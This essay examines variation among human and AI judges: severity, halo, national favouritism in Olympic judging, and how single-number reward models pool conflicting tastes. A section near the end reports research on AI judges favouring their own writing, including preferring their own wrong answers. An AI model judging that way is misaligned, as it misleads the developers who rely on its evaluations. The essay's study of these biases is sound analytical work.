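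A developer who has human scores for some of the essays can estimate an AI judge's severity and subtract it. Using 100 such essays, Sunkavalli reduced the average error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Fitting a line instead of subtracting a constant reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed about particular essays. Subtracting a constant doesn't remove this interaction between judge and essay, which accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the Portuguese scores, almost as much as the 16.7% due to severity.

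Severity was not always constant. In two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 AI judges tested were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. In Portuguese, rewording the scoring instructions barely changed which judges were harshest, but in English it changed this considerably. A severity correction that a developer estimates on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

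### Halo

When one judge scores several criteria, a good impression on one can raise the scores on the others. A judge who likes an essay's opening may also score its grammar and argument generously. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920. Subtracting a constant from the judge's scores won't remove it, because the impression differs from essay to essay.

Halo is also hard to measure, since people who argue well often write grammatically too, and would score high on both criteria even without it. Sunkavalli first fitted a Rasch model to get the expected score on each criterion, then checked whether a judge who exceeded the expected score on one criterion tended to exceed it on the others. In the Portuguese data, the differences between actual and expected scores had an average correlation of 0.26 across criteria. With that correlation, averaging five criterion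 scores reduces error only about as much as averaging two and a half independent ones.

The planned comparison suggested that AI judges had at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared Portuguese essays scored on one list of criteria with English essays scored on another. When Sunkavalli had the AI judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, the result reversed, and no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. The human raters' figures were between 0 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to their scores alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 when it was fitted to their scores and the AI judges' together. The measure varies too much with these choices to settle whether AI judges or people have more halo.

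There is less doubt about the remedy, which is to ask AI judges about each criterion in a separate call. Doing so cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges in this test improved. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) already has its AI judges consider one criterion at a time in the main runs, to avoid halo.

### AI judges on a human scale

A researcher can place AI judges on a scale that people have already set, instead of comparing average scores. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this in *Rating the Raters*, using social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions, ranging from general sentiment to calls for genocide. They held fixed the human estimates of each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty, and estimated the severity of nine AI models on 70 heavily rated comments. A high score here means more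 hateful, so a "severe" judge is one who tends to rate comments as less hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, and so closer to people.

They also found that high agreement can hide a scale that works badly. On the question about violence, the AI judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, but the thresholds between the five answers were out of order. When that happens, at least one of the middle answers is never the most likely choice for any comment, so the five-point scale has fewer than five useful points. The remedy is to merge answers, as the creators of the dataset had already done for human raters on several questions.

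A single severity was too simple for these judges as well. They applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, but were generally less ready to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for genocide. Severity also depended on whom a comment attacked. All nine models more readily rated comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity predicted, and were mostly less ready to do so for comments about gay people. The statistical model can detect such a pattern, but cannot determine whether it reflects prejudice, a defensible view of which comments do more harm, or a quirk of the human scores the model starts from.

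People and AI judges can also find different cases hard, even after severity is removed. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to the ratings of 17 fairly small open-weight models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37. For each summary and criterion, they also measured how far the actual scores lay from the scores the Rasch models predicted. These distances correlated at only 0.15 between people and AI judges. When they used only the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges, agreement about quality rose considerably, but agreement about the hard cases stayed close to zero. AI judges had more trouble with consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, while people had more trouble with coherence.

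### What the model leaves over

Cong and colleagues caution that these distances can reflect disagreement between judges, a poorly fitting model, or a pattern the model has no term for. The same caution applies to every Rasch analysis. The documentation for the standard software, Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, describes a judge as an "independent expert" rather than a "scoring machine". But in the basic formula, judges can differ only in how harsh or lenient they are, and any other difference, including one of taste, counts as misfit.

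In the invented panel, after the model removes each judge's average severity, D and E still score Z about 1.7 points higher than the model predicts, and X about 1.7 points lower. The estimated qualities are 7.1 for Y, 6.8 for Z and 6.6 for X, so Y comes out as the best performance, though none of the five judges put it first.

An analyst can add terms for particular judges and kinds of performance, as Sachdeva and Boudol did. This would describe the split more accurately but would not explain it. Researchers also use the model to find suspicious judges, as Anderlucci, Lubisco and Mignani did in *Investigating the judges' performance in a national competition of sport dance*. On this panel, such a search would pick out D and E first, whatever their reasons.

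## Favouritism and how to tell it from taste

Suppose judge D in the invented panel comes from the same country as performer Z. D's mark of 8.5 then looks suspicious, because the other four judges averaged 6.35. But judge E, who comes from a different country, gave Z an even higher mark.

Severity can't explain either mark, because D and E also gave X the two lowest scores on the panel. Favouritism or taste could explain each. Both are interactions between judge and performance, and they differ only in whether the agreed standard permits the judge's reason.

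The rules of freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a long channel of snow, explicitly distinguish favouritism from taste. Judges must be unbiased about nationality, race, gender and sponsors, but may let personal preference, such as a liking for one style of jumping, influence their scores (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026, *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*).

Favouritism can be unintentional. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) describes experiments by Diane Ste-Marie in which gymnastics judges gave higher scores to gymnasts they had seen more often, and the effect did not depend on remembering them. If the standard covers only the routine, familiarity with the gymnast is not a valid reason for a higher score, even if the judge did not intend to favour anyone. A reward model would learn unintentional favouritism as readily as the deliberate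 kind.

### The standard test

Comparing the average mark that judges give compatriots with the average they give everyone else doesn't measure favouritism, because countries with good athletes also tend to supply judges. At the 2022 Winter Olympics, snowboarding judges gave compatriots 52.4 points out of 100 on average and other riders 50.2. Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, compared the judges' marks with their colleagues' marks for the same runs. The bonus for compatriots was then only 0.36 points. Most of the 2.2-point gap came from differences between the runs and between the judges.

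The usual method fits this equation:

score = performance + judge + β × (1 if judge and performer share a country, otherwise 0) + error

The performance term is the same for every judge who scored that performance, so it absorbs quality, while the judge term absorbs severity. β is then the average bonus judges give to compatriots.

D scored Z 2.15 points above the average of the other four judges, and scored X and Y 0.95 points below it on average, so D's bonus for Z is 3.1 points. E has no national tie to Z, but the same calculation gives E a bonus of 3.2. These similar bonuses fit a taste that D and E share better than they fit D's patriotism, although they would also fit an agreement between the two judges.

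The test assumes that having a judge from the athlete's country on the panel does not change how the other judges mark. The measured bonus is too small if the others raise their marks to stay close to a biased judge, and too large if they lower them to cancel the bias. According to Braeunig's review, the economist Eric Zitzewitz found that the other judges raised their marks in figure skating and lowered them in ski jumping. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski found neither effect in a later study of ski jumping, according to the abstract in the University of Tübingen's *International media features study on professional ski jumping* (2021).

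### How large the bonus is

Braeunig found 34 studies that had looked for a bonus for compatriots in international sport. Half of them did not account for judges' severity. Twelve used regressions that did, and these found a bonus in figure skating, ski jumping, diving, dressage and several kinds of gymnastics. The comparable bonuses ranged from 13% to 50% of the within-performance standard deviation, the usual spread of judges' marks for a single performance.

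In ski jumping, officials measure the distance electronically and five judges mark the style. Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* summarises a study by Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, who analysed 76,775 style marks from 203 competitions between 2010 and 2017. Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 points more than their colleagues did for similar jumps. This is a small number of points, but it is about three-quarters of the within-jump standard deviation of 0.3. French, Czech and Polish judges also gave compatriots significant bonuses, while Norwegian and Finnish judges gave none. The bonus was larger for judges from countries that score worse on an index of perceived corruption, but this correlation does not show that any particular judge was corrupt.

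Even small bonuses can matter in close contests. Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) describes another ski jumping study, which estimated that having a compatriot on the panel gives a jumper an advantage of at least 0.3 points, and that this could change almost 20% of final rankings.

Gymnastics varies more. Heiniger and Mercier expressed the bonus as a multiple of the error that an average judge makes at that level of performance:

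| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight in finals |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 | 0.30 (not significant) |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Aerobic | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |

For the best men in finals, the bonus is between 0.06 and 0.15 points out of 10. Some judges gave bonuses two to three times as large as an average judge's error. National averages are a poor guide to such individuals. In men's artistic gymnastics, South Korean judges had a high average bonus and Dutch judges a slightly negative one, but both countries had good and bad judges.

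When Heiniger and Mercier removed the marks that judges had given compatriots, the final order changed in 42% of the all-around finals, and in one of them the podium changed. This figure probably overstates the effect of favouritism, because removing any judge's marks would reorder some close finishes. Heiniger and Mercier do not report how often that would happen.

BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* compared each judge's score with the average of the others on the panel. Across more than 1,600 performances in 2016 and 2017, judges gave compatriots an average of 3.4 points more than the rest of the panel did. Totals at the previous Olympics ranged from the 40s to above 220. Of more than 200 judges, 27 favoured compatriots so consistently that chance would produce such a pattern less than once in 100,000 times.

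The International Skating Union (ISU), which runs figure skating, had its own algorithm for catching outlying scores. When BuzzFeed News rebuilt the algorithm from public documents, it flagged barely 1% of the technical scores. The algorithm checked each performance separately, so it could not detect a judge who added a modest bonus at every competition.

The bonus persisted at the 2026 Winter Olympics, where skaters could expect 1.93 more points from a judge of their own country in the short programme and 3.34 more in the long one, according to Akabas (2026), an analyst at the sports business outlet Sportico. Drawing on the same analysis, Sauertieg (2026) reports in *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* that 100 programmes had a judge of the skater's nationality on the panel. That judge gave the highest score 27 times and the lowest twice. An unbiased judge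 on a panel of nine would be expected to give each about 11 times.

### Why the bonus does not prove favouritism

Liu and Shen point out that the size of the bonus figure skating judges give their compatriots does not show what causes it. The judges may want their compatriots to win, or they may have learned their idea of good skating in the same national system as those skaters and applied it honestly to everyone.

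More data of the same kind won't distinguish favouritism from taste. A larger sample makes the estimate of β more precise, but both explanations predict a positive β. The odds of 1 in 100,000 rule out luck but don't change how likely taste is. Some judges may also be influenced by both favouritism and taste.

The schooling explanation is plausible. Skating judges start out in local clubs, rise through their national federation and often advise the skaters they later mark. Snowboarders and their judges mix internationally from early on. If shared schooling causes the bonus, the bonus should be larger in skating than in snowboarding. Braeunig tested this with 25,164 scores from the 2022 Olympics and found a bonus of 0.12 standard deviations in skating and 0.01 in snowboarding.

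This supports the schooling explanation only weakly. National federations nominate skating judges, while the international ski federation appoints snowboarding judges, so skating judges may also have more reason to please their federation. Skating also has more complicated scoring rules, and the snowboarding data came from only eight judges. The units exaggerate the contrast too. Braeunig divided each bonus by the standard deviation of all the scores, which is 28 points in snowboarding because good and bad runs differ so much. Judges scoring the same run differ far less. In freeski halfpipe, which uses the same 100-point scale, Krumer and colleagues found an average difference of 2.4 points between judges. A bonus of 0.36 points is about 15% of that difference, which no longer looks negligible.

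Braeunig also found that the bonus was almost the same for choreography and interpretation as for single jumps and spins, at 0.122 and 0.123 standard deviations. This fits the schooling explanation less well, because one might expect a bonus that came from national taste to be larger for choreography and interpretation. However, a judge's idea of a well-executed jump can also come from schooling.

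### Evidence that can separate them

If a judge cannot tell who performed, nationality cannot influence the score directly. So if a bonus disappears when the performer's identity is hidden, the judge was responding to identity, and if it remains, it probably reflects something in the work. Identity is hard to hide on an ice rink, where judges know the skaters' faces, but easy to hide with an essay, unless the judge recognises the author's style.

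Swapping labels is more informative. A researcher shows the same work to different judges, chosen at random, and tells some that the author is a compatriot and others that the author is foreign. The work is identical, so any difference between the groups' average scores beyond random error comes from the label. If the researcher also varies the style, the experiment measures both effects. Suppose neutral judges consider two essays equally good, one in the style of the judges' own country and one in a foreign style, and the judges give these average scores:

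| | Author described as compatriot | Author described as foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Home style | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Foreign style | 7.4 | 7.2 |

In ordinary competition data, a judge's compatriots mostly have the home style and foreigners mostly don't, so an analyst sees only the 8.0 and the 7.2 and reports a national bonus of 0.8. The experiment shows that 0.6 of that bonus is due to style and 0.2 to nationality. If the standard permits either style, only the 0.2 is favouritism.

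Sport sometimes allows a rough version of this comparison, because a skater's style doesn't always match their nationality. Some foreign skaters trained in the judge's own tradition, and some of the judge's compatriots trained abroad. During the Cold War, the marks of East and West German skating judges were positively correlated although their governments were opponents, and some researchers took this as a sign that culture mattered more than politics. Braeunig considers the statistics behind that finding badly flawed.

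Favouritism can also show in how judges treat a compatriot's closest rivals. A judge who wants the compatriot to win has a reason to mark those rivals down, which a preference for a national style would not provide. Heiniger and Mercier found no significant penalty for such rivals in any discipline. According to Braeunig's review, their later analysis did find one in women's artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, but it was only 5–7% of the within-performance standard deviation. In surfing, where athletes compete head to head, Sampaio found that judges marked down a compatriot's opponent when the compatriot was in danger of losing, and did so less when the compatriot was already ahead. Taste can hardly explain that pattern, but the study did not control for severity.

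Favouritism might also grow with the stakes, whereas taste should be the same in a qualifying round and a final. The rise in the bonus in men's gymnastics events from 0.43 to 0.68 does not establish such growth, because both figures are multiples of a judge's usual error, which shrinks as performances improve. The usual error is 0.24 at a mark of 8.0 and 0.15 at a mark of 9.0, so the bonus equals 0.10 points in both cases. A judge who always added a tenth of a point would show the same rise. Heiniger and Mercier acknowledge that the bonus in points need not be larger for the best gymnasts, though they still conclude that judges "bend the rules further when it counts".

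Results from other sports conflict. Braeunig lists seven studies that found no increase in the bonus with the stakes. BuzzFeed News (2018) reported that the average bonus in skating was 3.9 points at the 2018 Olympics and 3.4 in the earlier competitions, but the judges were partly different. In Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014), Zitzewitz says that in minor competitions ski jumping judges are less nationalistic and skating judges are more nationalistic, and attributes the difference to who selects the judges for the Olympics. Important events also attract more scrutiny, so a judge who deliberately favours compatriots might hold back there. A bonus that doesn't grow with the stakes is therefore only weak evidence against deliberate favouritism.

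### The 2026 Olympic ice dance

On 11 February 2026, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the Olympic ice dance with 225.82 points, 1.43 more than Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States. In the free dance, the longer of the event's two programmes, the French judge gave the French couple 137.45 and the Americans 129.74.

Five of the nine judges preferred the Americans in that programme, according to Slate's *The Ice Dancing Judging Scandal That Has American Fans Furious* (2026). The French couple still scored higher because the result depends on averages, so the size of each judge's preference counts. Newsday (2026) reported that the Americans would have won without the French judge's marks.

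The ISU defended the panel in Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026), saying that a range of scores is normal, that the highest and lowest marks for each element are typically dropped, and that it had "full confidence in the scores given". It did not find any wrongdoing by the judge. Dropping the highest and lowest marks can limit how much one judge changes the result, but it doesn't explain why the judge gave those marks.

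By the standard test, the French judge's marks show an interaction. Her score for the Americans was the lowest on the panel, and her score for the French was the second-highest, according to The Express Tribune (2026). But most of the panel seems to prefer compatriots, so the dispute over her marks is partly a dispute over a shared habit. Slate notes that the American judge gave the Americans their highest score and the French their third-lowest, and that the Spanish, Italian and Canadian judges each gave a couple from their own country its highest score. Of the 15 couples in the free dance who had a compatriot on the panel, 14 got an above-average score from that judge.

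The available evidence doesn't show why she marked this way. She also favoured the French couple by a wide margin in the other programme, and at the Grand Prix Final in December she had put the Americans only narrowly ahead in the free dance. Newsday presents the December marks as questionable too, but someone who simply admired the French couple's skating would also have preferred it repeatedly. Her low score for the Americans, the French couple's closest rivals, fits favouritism somewhat better, though a judge who loves one style may well dislike another.

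A better test would compare the judge's marks for French couples who skate differently with her marks for foreign couples who skate similarly. Fournier Beaudry used to compete for Canada, so one could also compare how French judges marked her before and after she changed country. But she also changed partner, so either change could explain a difference in her marks.

Official punishment is also a poor guide to which judges show favouritism. After the 2018 Olympics, the ISU suspended two Chinese judges for national bias. Dumoulin and Mercier found in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* that both were biased, but that many other judges were too, some more severely.

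### AI judges and their own writing

Developers often ask an AI judge to score text that the same model wrote. If the judge scores this text higher than its quality merits, researchers call this self-preference. The standard test for favouring compatriots also applies here if "same model" replaces "same country" in the equation. The other judges should come from different model families, since models from the same family may share the preference.

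Shared training is an even more serious rival explanation when an AI model judges its own outputs. A skater and a judge from the same country may have had some of the same teachers, but a model judging its own work had exactly the same training as the writer. If that training made the model favour balanced sentences and tidy endings, it will tend to write them and may also reward them in anyone's work. That would be a taste, although a developer might not want a reward model to learn it.

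Hiding the author's name may not prevent favouritism, because models can sometimes recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those of people and other models better than chance. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at this, the models' preference for their own summaries grew or shrank accordingly. This suggests that, at least in these older models, the preference depends partly on who wrote the text and not only on its style.

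A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked for correctness in a way that poems and stories cannot. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified, because their answers were more often correct. But models also tended to prefer their own answers when these were wrong, which the quality of the answers cannot explain.

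A developer can test for favouritism by swapping the labels on any text. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to human judges, who compared texts by people with texts by AI models. The judges could not tell the two kinds apart without labels, but when labels were shown, they clearly preferred whatever was labelled as human writing, even if the researchers had switched the labels. Their preference depended on the label, so it was not a taste for human prose.

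Whether it was favouritism depends on what the judges were asked to assess. If the instructions ask only how good the writing is, judges should not consider authorship, and a reward model trained on those judgments would learn partly from the authorship labels. The judges of a literary prize, by contrast, may reasonably consider whether a person wrote the book. To run any of these tests, developers need a record of who or what wrote each output, who judged it, and what the judge knew about the author.

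## Differences of taste and what a single reward does with them

Two careful judges who are equally harsh and don't know who wrote a text can still disagree about it because one prefers plain prose and the other prefers ornate prose. Each would choose the same way again next week, and neither judgment contains an error that statistics could correct. A standard reward model gives each output a single number, so it can't match both judges' preferences.

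An argument for respecting such disagreements has four steps:

1. No standard of quality exists apart from what judges say.
2. These particular judges are competent and unbiased.
3. So when they disagree, neither side is mistaken.
4. A reward should not overrule a judge who is not mistaken.

In sport, the first step is largely false, because officials have written much of the standard into rules. A gymnastics judge who overlooks bent knees because the routine was lovely has made a mistake, regardless of taste. People with their own tastes wrote those rules, but the rules no longer depend on who is judging.

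Developers do something similar when they give annotators a scoring guide. Annotators for WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, had to check whether a story shows events through action and dialogue instead of telling the reader about them. "Show, don't tell" was a slogan of American writing programmes in the 1940s and 1950s. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) recounts how a nearly opposite slogan, "Find your voice", took over in the next two decades. An annotator who gives top marks to a chatty narrator may break the guide without misjudging the story, because the guide settles the dispute only by adopting one of the tastes.

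### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that taste has a standard even without a rule book, and that this standard is the "joint verdict" of good critics. He rejected the view that every sentiment is right because it refers to nothing beyond itself, pointing out that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. Good critics are rare. They have sound sense, practice, wide experience of other works, freedom from prejudice, and "delicacy", the ability to notice small qualities.

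Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The two tasters disagreed but were both right, and averaging the whole company's opinions would have lost what each had noticed. Hume adds that their palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been harder to prove, and a developer who collects judgments of poems never has that kind of proof.

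Hume admits that the question of how to recognise a good critic is embarrassing, but insists that it is a question of fact. A developer can investigate parts of it. Repeating questions exposes inconsistent judges, swapping author labels exposes prejudice, and planting flaws in texts would test delicacy. None of these tests requires knowing which text is best, so the developer doesn't need the judges' verdict to choose the judges. The tests can show that a judge is unqualified, but a judge who passes them all may still lack a quality they don't measure.

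Even true judges will sometimes disagree, and Hume blames nobody when the cause is temperament or the manners of one's age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person prefers simplicity and another ornament, and no standard can decide between them. If skating judges favour compatriots because they learned the same national style, Hume would partly excuse them, although he expects an educated critic to make allowances for foreign manners.

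He adds that a critic may prefer one style but is wrong to approve of that style alone and condemn the rest. On this view, judge D in the invented panel can prefer Z to X without being at fault, but it is harder to excuse D for giving only 5.0 to a performance that A and B scored at 8 or more.

### Can both judges be right?

Max Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. His example is a dispute over whether Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, between two people who know both painters' work well. Most people, he thinks, find it plausible that neither is at fault. Yet a short argument seems to rule this out:

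- If Matisse is better, the person who denies it believes something untrue.
- If Matisse is not better, the person who affirms it believes something untrue.
- Believing something untrue is a mistake, so in either case someone has made one.

Realists accept the conclusion. A moderate realist adds that one of the two people is wrong even though both may have weighed the evidence perfectly. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because a flawless method would then lead to a false belief.

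Another response is that the two people don't contradict each other, because "Matisse is better" only means "I prefer Matisse". But someone who changes their mind after looking at more paintings can sensibly say, "I did prefer Matisse, but I was wrong to think him better." That would make no sense if "better" only meant "preferred".

Kölbel's own solution is to make truth in matters of taste relative to a person's perspective, so that a mistake is a belief that is untrue from the believer's own perspective. People can still make mistakes, for instance by misremembering a painting, but two people with different perspectives can disagree without either being mistaken.

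Crispin Wright reports that most theorists now reject faultless disagreement as incoherent. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the kind of disagreement people have about taste is compatible with realism.

A developer needs only the weaker claim that nobody can show which judge is mistaken, which even a strict realist can accept. But the dispute affects what a pooled reward means. If one side is right, combining many judges might bring the reward closer to the truth. If truth depends on perspective, a reward halfway between A's opinion and D's describes neither perspective; it is a compromise the developer has chosen, and more data won't make it more accurate.

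### One policy still has to produce something

The last step of the argument, that a reward should not overrule a judge who is not mistaken, is impossible to follow as a strict rule. A policy asked for a poem has to write one, and if half the judges want it plain and half want it ornate, any poem will disappoint some of them.

A developer can overrule some judges without implying that they are wrong, just as a magazine editor can insist on plain prose without claiming that ornate prose is bad. A policy has more freedom than a magazine, because it can write differently for different readers if its reward model represents their tastes separately. If the reward model gives each output only one number, the developer has to favour some tastes over others. Even then, it is reasonable to expect the reward model not to treat the overruled judges' taste as random error, as the standard fit does.

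### Pooling the five judges

The invented panel shows how this happens. Each of the five judges makes three comparisons, so each performance takes part in ten:

| Performance | Average score | Comparisons won | Bradley–Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.58 | 6 of 10 | 0.27 |
| Y | 7.14 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Z | 6.78 | 4 of 10 | −0.27 |

Y has the highest average score and is every judge's second choice. A, B and C each score Y 0.5 or 0.6 points lower than X, but D and E each score it 2.2 points higher. Comparisons don't record the size of these differences. A's slight preference for X over Y counts as much as D's strong preference for Y over X, so X comes first because most judges prefer it to Y.

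From these rewards, the formula predicts that a judge will prefer X to Y 57% of the time and X to Z 63% of the time. The actual figure is 60% for both pairs, so the fit looks good, but no judge on the panel is that undecided. Bradley–Terry represents the three-to-two split as a weak preference that every judge shares, and treats D and E's taste as part of the noise.

Training then turns the weak preference into a strong one. Suppose a policy starts by producing performances like X, Y and Z equally often. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of τ = 0.1, the best policy under the usual objective produces performances like X 93% of the time and performances like Z 0.4% of the time, even though two in five judges liked Z best.

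### Why the fit follows the Borda count

The number of comparisons a candidate wins is also its score in a Borda count, a voting method named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. X gets 6 points, Y gets 5 and Z gets 4.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when judgments depend on "hidden context", a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs by the average probability that a judge prefers them to the other outputs, which gives the same order as the Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects judgments but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the judge was. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give any output any reward, and comparisons that cover all pairs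 equally often.

The best fit makes each output's total predicted wins across all rivals equal its total actual wins. X's predicted win rates against its two rivals, 57% and 63%, add up to the same total as its actual rates of 60% against each. An output with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must also have won more comparisons.

The reward model shares a well-known weakness of the Borda count, which is that whose taste wins can depend on which outputs the developer happened to sample. Suppose the developer adds two slightly worse versions of Z, which every judge ranks just below Z. D and E now put Z above four rivals instead of two. Z gets 14 points, X gets 12 and Y gets 11, so Z has the highest reward, although three of the five judges still prefer X to Z.

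Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot advising students on college admissions. Most users are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers satisfaction by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises by 1.2 points, but the comparisons show only that 80% prefer answers without the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. Scores can record how much people care, but only if a point means the same to every judge and nobody exaggerates.

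A single reward can badly undervalue outputs that divide judges. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues assigned each option a number from 0 to 1. Options up to 0.8 were worth their number, while those above 0.8 were worth twice their number in half the cases and nothing in the other half. These divisive options were the most valuable on average, but the fitted reward closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option at 0.9 no higher than one at 0.4.

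Random error does much less harm. If the hidden differences are independent errors with the same distribution for every output, comparisons normally recover the order of average values. Differences of taste break this condition, because a judge who dislikes ornate prose will mark down every ornate text.

Conflicting instructions can have the same effect as conflicting tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, while a model trained on both sets of judgments did so for 25.1%.

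### Predicting taste without the errors

Pooling should do the least damage where judges agree, and nearly all judges dislike bad grammar and false statements. A reward model could therefore learn a lot about errors and little about style. WritingPreferenceBench tests reward models on preferences between texts without such errors.

Its creators had 20 language models write five responses to each prompt, in 51 genres from poems to marketing emails. They removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers also rejected pairs of responses that differed greatly in length.

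*Beyond Correctness* contrasts the 52.7% accuracy of standard reward models on these pairs with 95% on RewardBench, a test that emphasises safety, factual errors and following instructions. The size of the drop is uncertain. One of the four standard models, Nvidia's AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, and its published English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genre groups, which looks like a copying error. A third model chose correctly on 62.6% of the English pairs, well above chance.

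The best of the three models that reason before choosing scores 81.8% in English, the headline figure, but the three average 64.6% over both languages. The best and weakest of them in English have the same number of parameters, so reasoning alone can't explain the gap between them. Fourteen general language models used as judges, several of which also reason at length, average 53.9%.

Some easy cues, such as length, also remained. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792.

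The low scores are consistent with pooled training teaching models more about errors than style, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation directly. A reward model that had perfectly learned some other group's taste could also score badly here. Only four people annotated the English texts, after eight hours of training that included discussing their disagreements over practice examples.

### Expert and general readers

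Chakrabarty and Dhillon compared two such groups on the same texts. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three language models from 2024 received the same instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the author's books, meaning that they trained it further on those texts. The 28 writers and 131 general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. The table shows how often a majority preferred the AI passage for quality:

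| Judges | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 17% | 62% |
| General readers | 56% | 69% |

With 150 pairs, 56% is too close to half to mean much. But *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reported that 516 general readers preferred the prompted AI passages by a margin very unlikely to arise by chance.

The general readers mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. The writers discussed imagery, tone and the narrator's perspective, and criticised passages that explained too much.

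This could be a difference in competence. The more confidently a detection program classified a prompted passage as AI writing, the less the writers liked it, and clichés explained about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't penalise such passages, and Hume might say they lacked the delicacy to notice the clichés. The writers also agreed with one another far more about the quality of the prompted passages, with an agreement coefficient of 0.41, compared with 0.08 among the general readers.

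But clarity is a real virtue, and a competent reader can want more of it. Low agreement among general readers may reflect many different tastes, as Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest, or careless answers. The writers trained in similar programmes, and the human passages they preferred were by one another, so they may have agreed because they were rewarding their shared training, as skating judges perhaps do.

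Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such groups without using information about who was an expert. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and variation in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a model to predict preferences from these features and recorded which features mattered most. The readers fell into two clusters. Most general readers were in one, where readability and sentence structure mattered more, and most critics and professional writers were in the other, where variety of theme, rhythm and emotion mattered more. Literature students were split between the two.

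This evidence is weaker than it seems. The general readers and the experts read different stories, by different AI models and human authors, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the stories. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's comparison avoids this problem.

### Whose taste should the reward serve?

When a developer pools everyone's judgments, the number of people recruited from each group determines how much that group's taste counts, even if the developer didn't intend it. The results of Chakrabarty and colleagues imply that a writer picks the prompted AI passage about 27% of the time and a general reader about 57%. If nine-tenths of the judgments came from general readers, the pooled figure would be 54%. Bradley–Terry would then give the AI passages a slightly higher reward, as if everyone were nearly indifferent, and the reward wouldn't show the writers' strong dislike.

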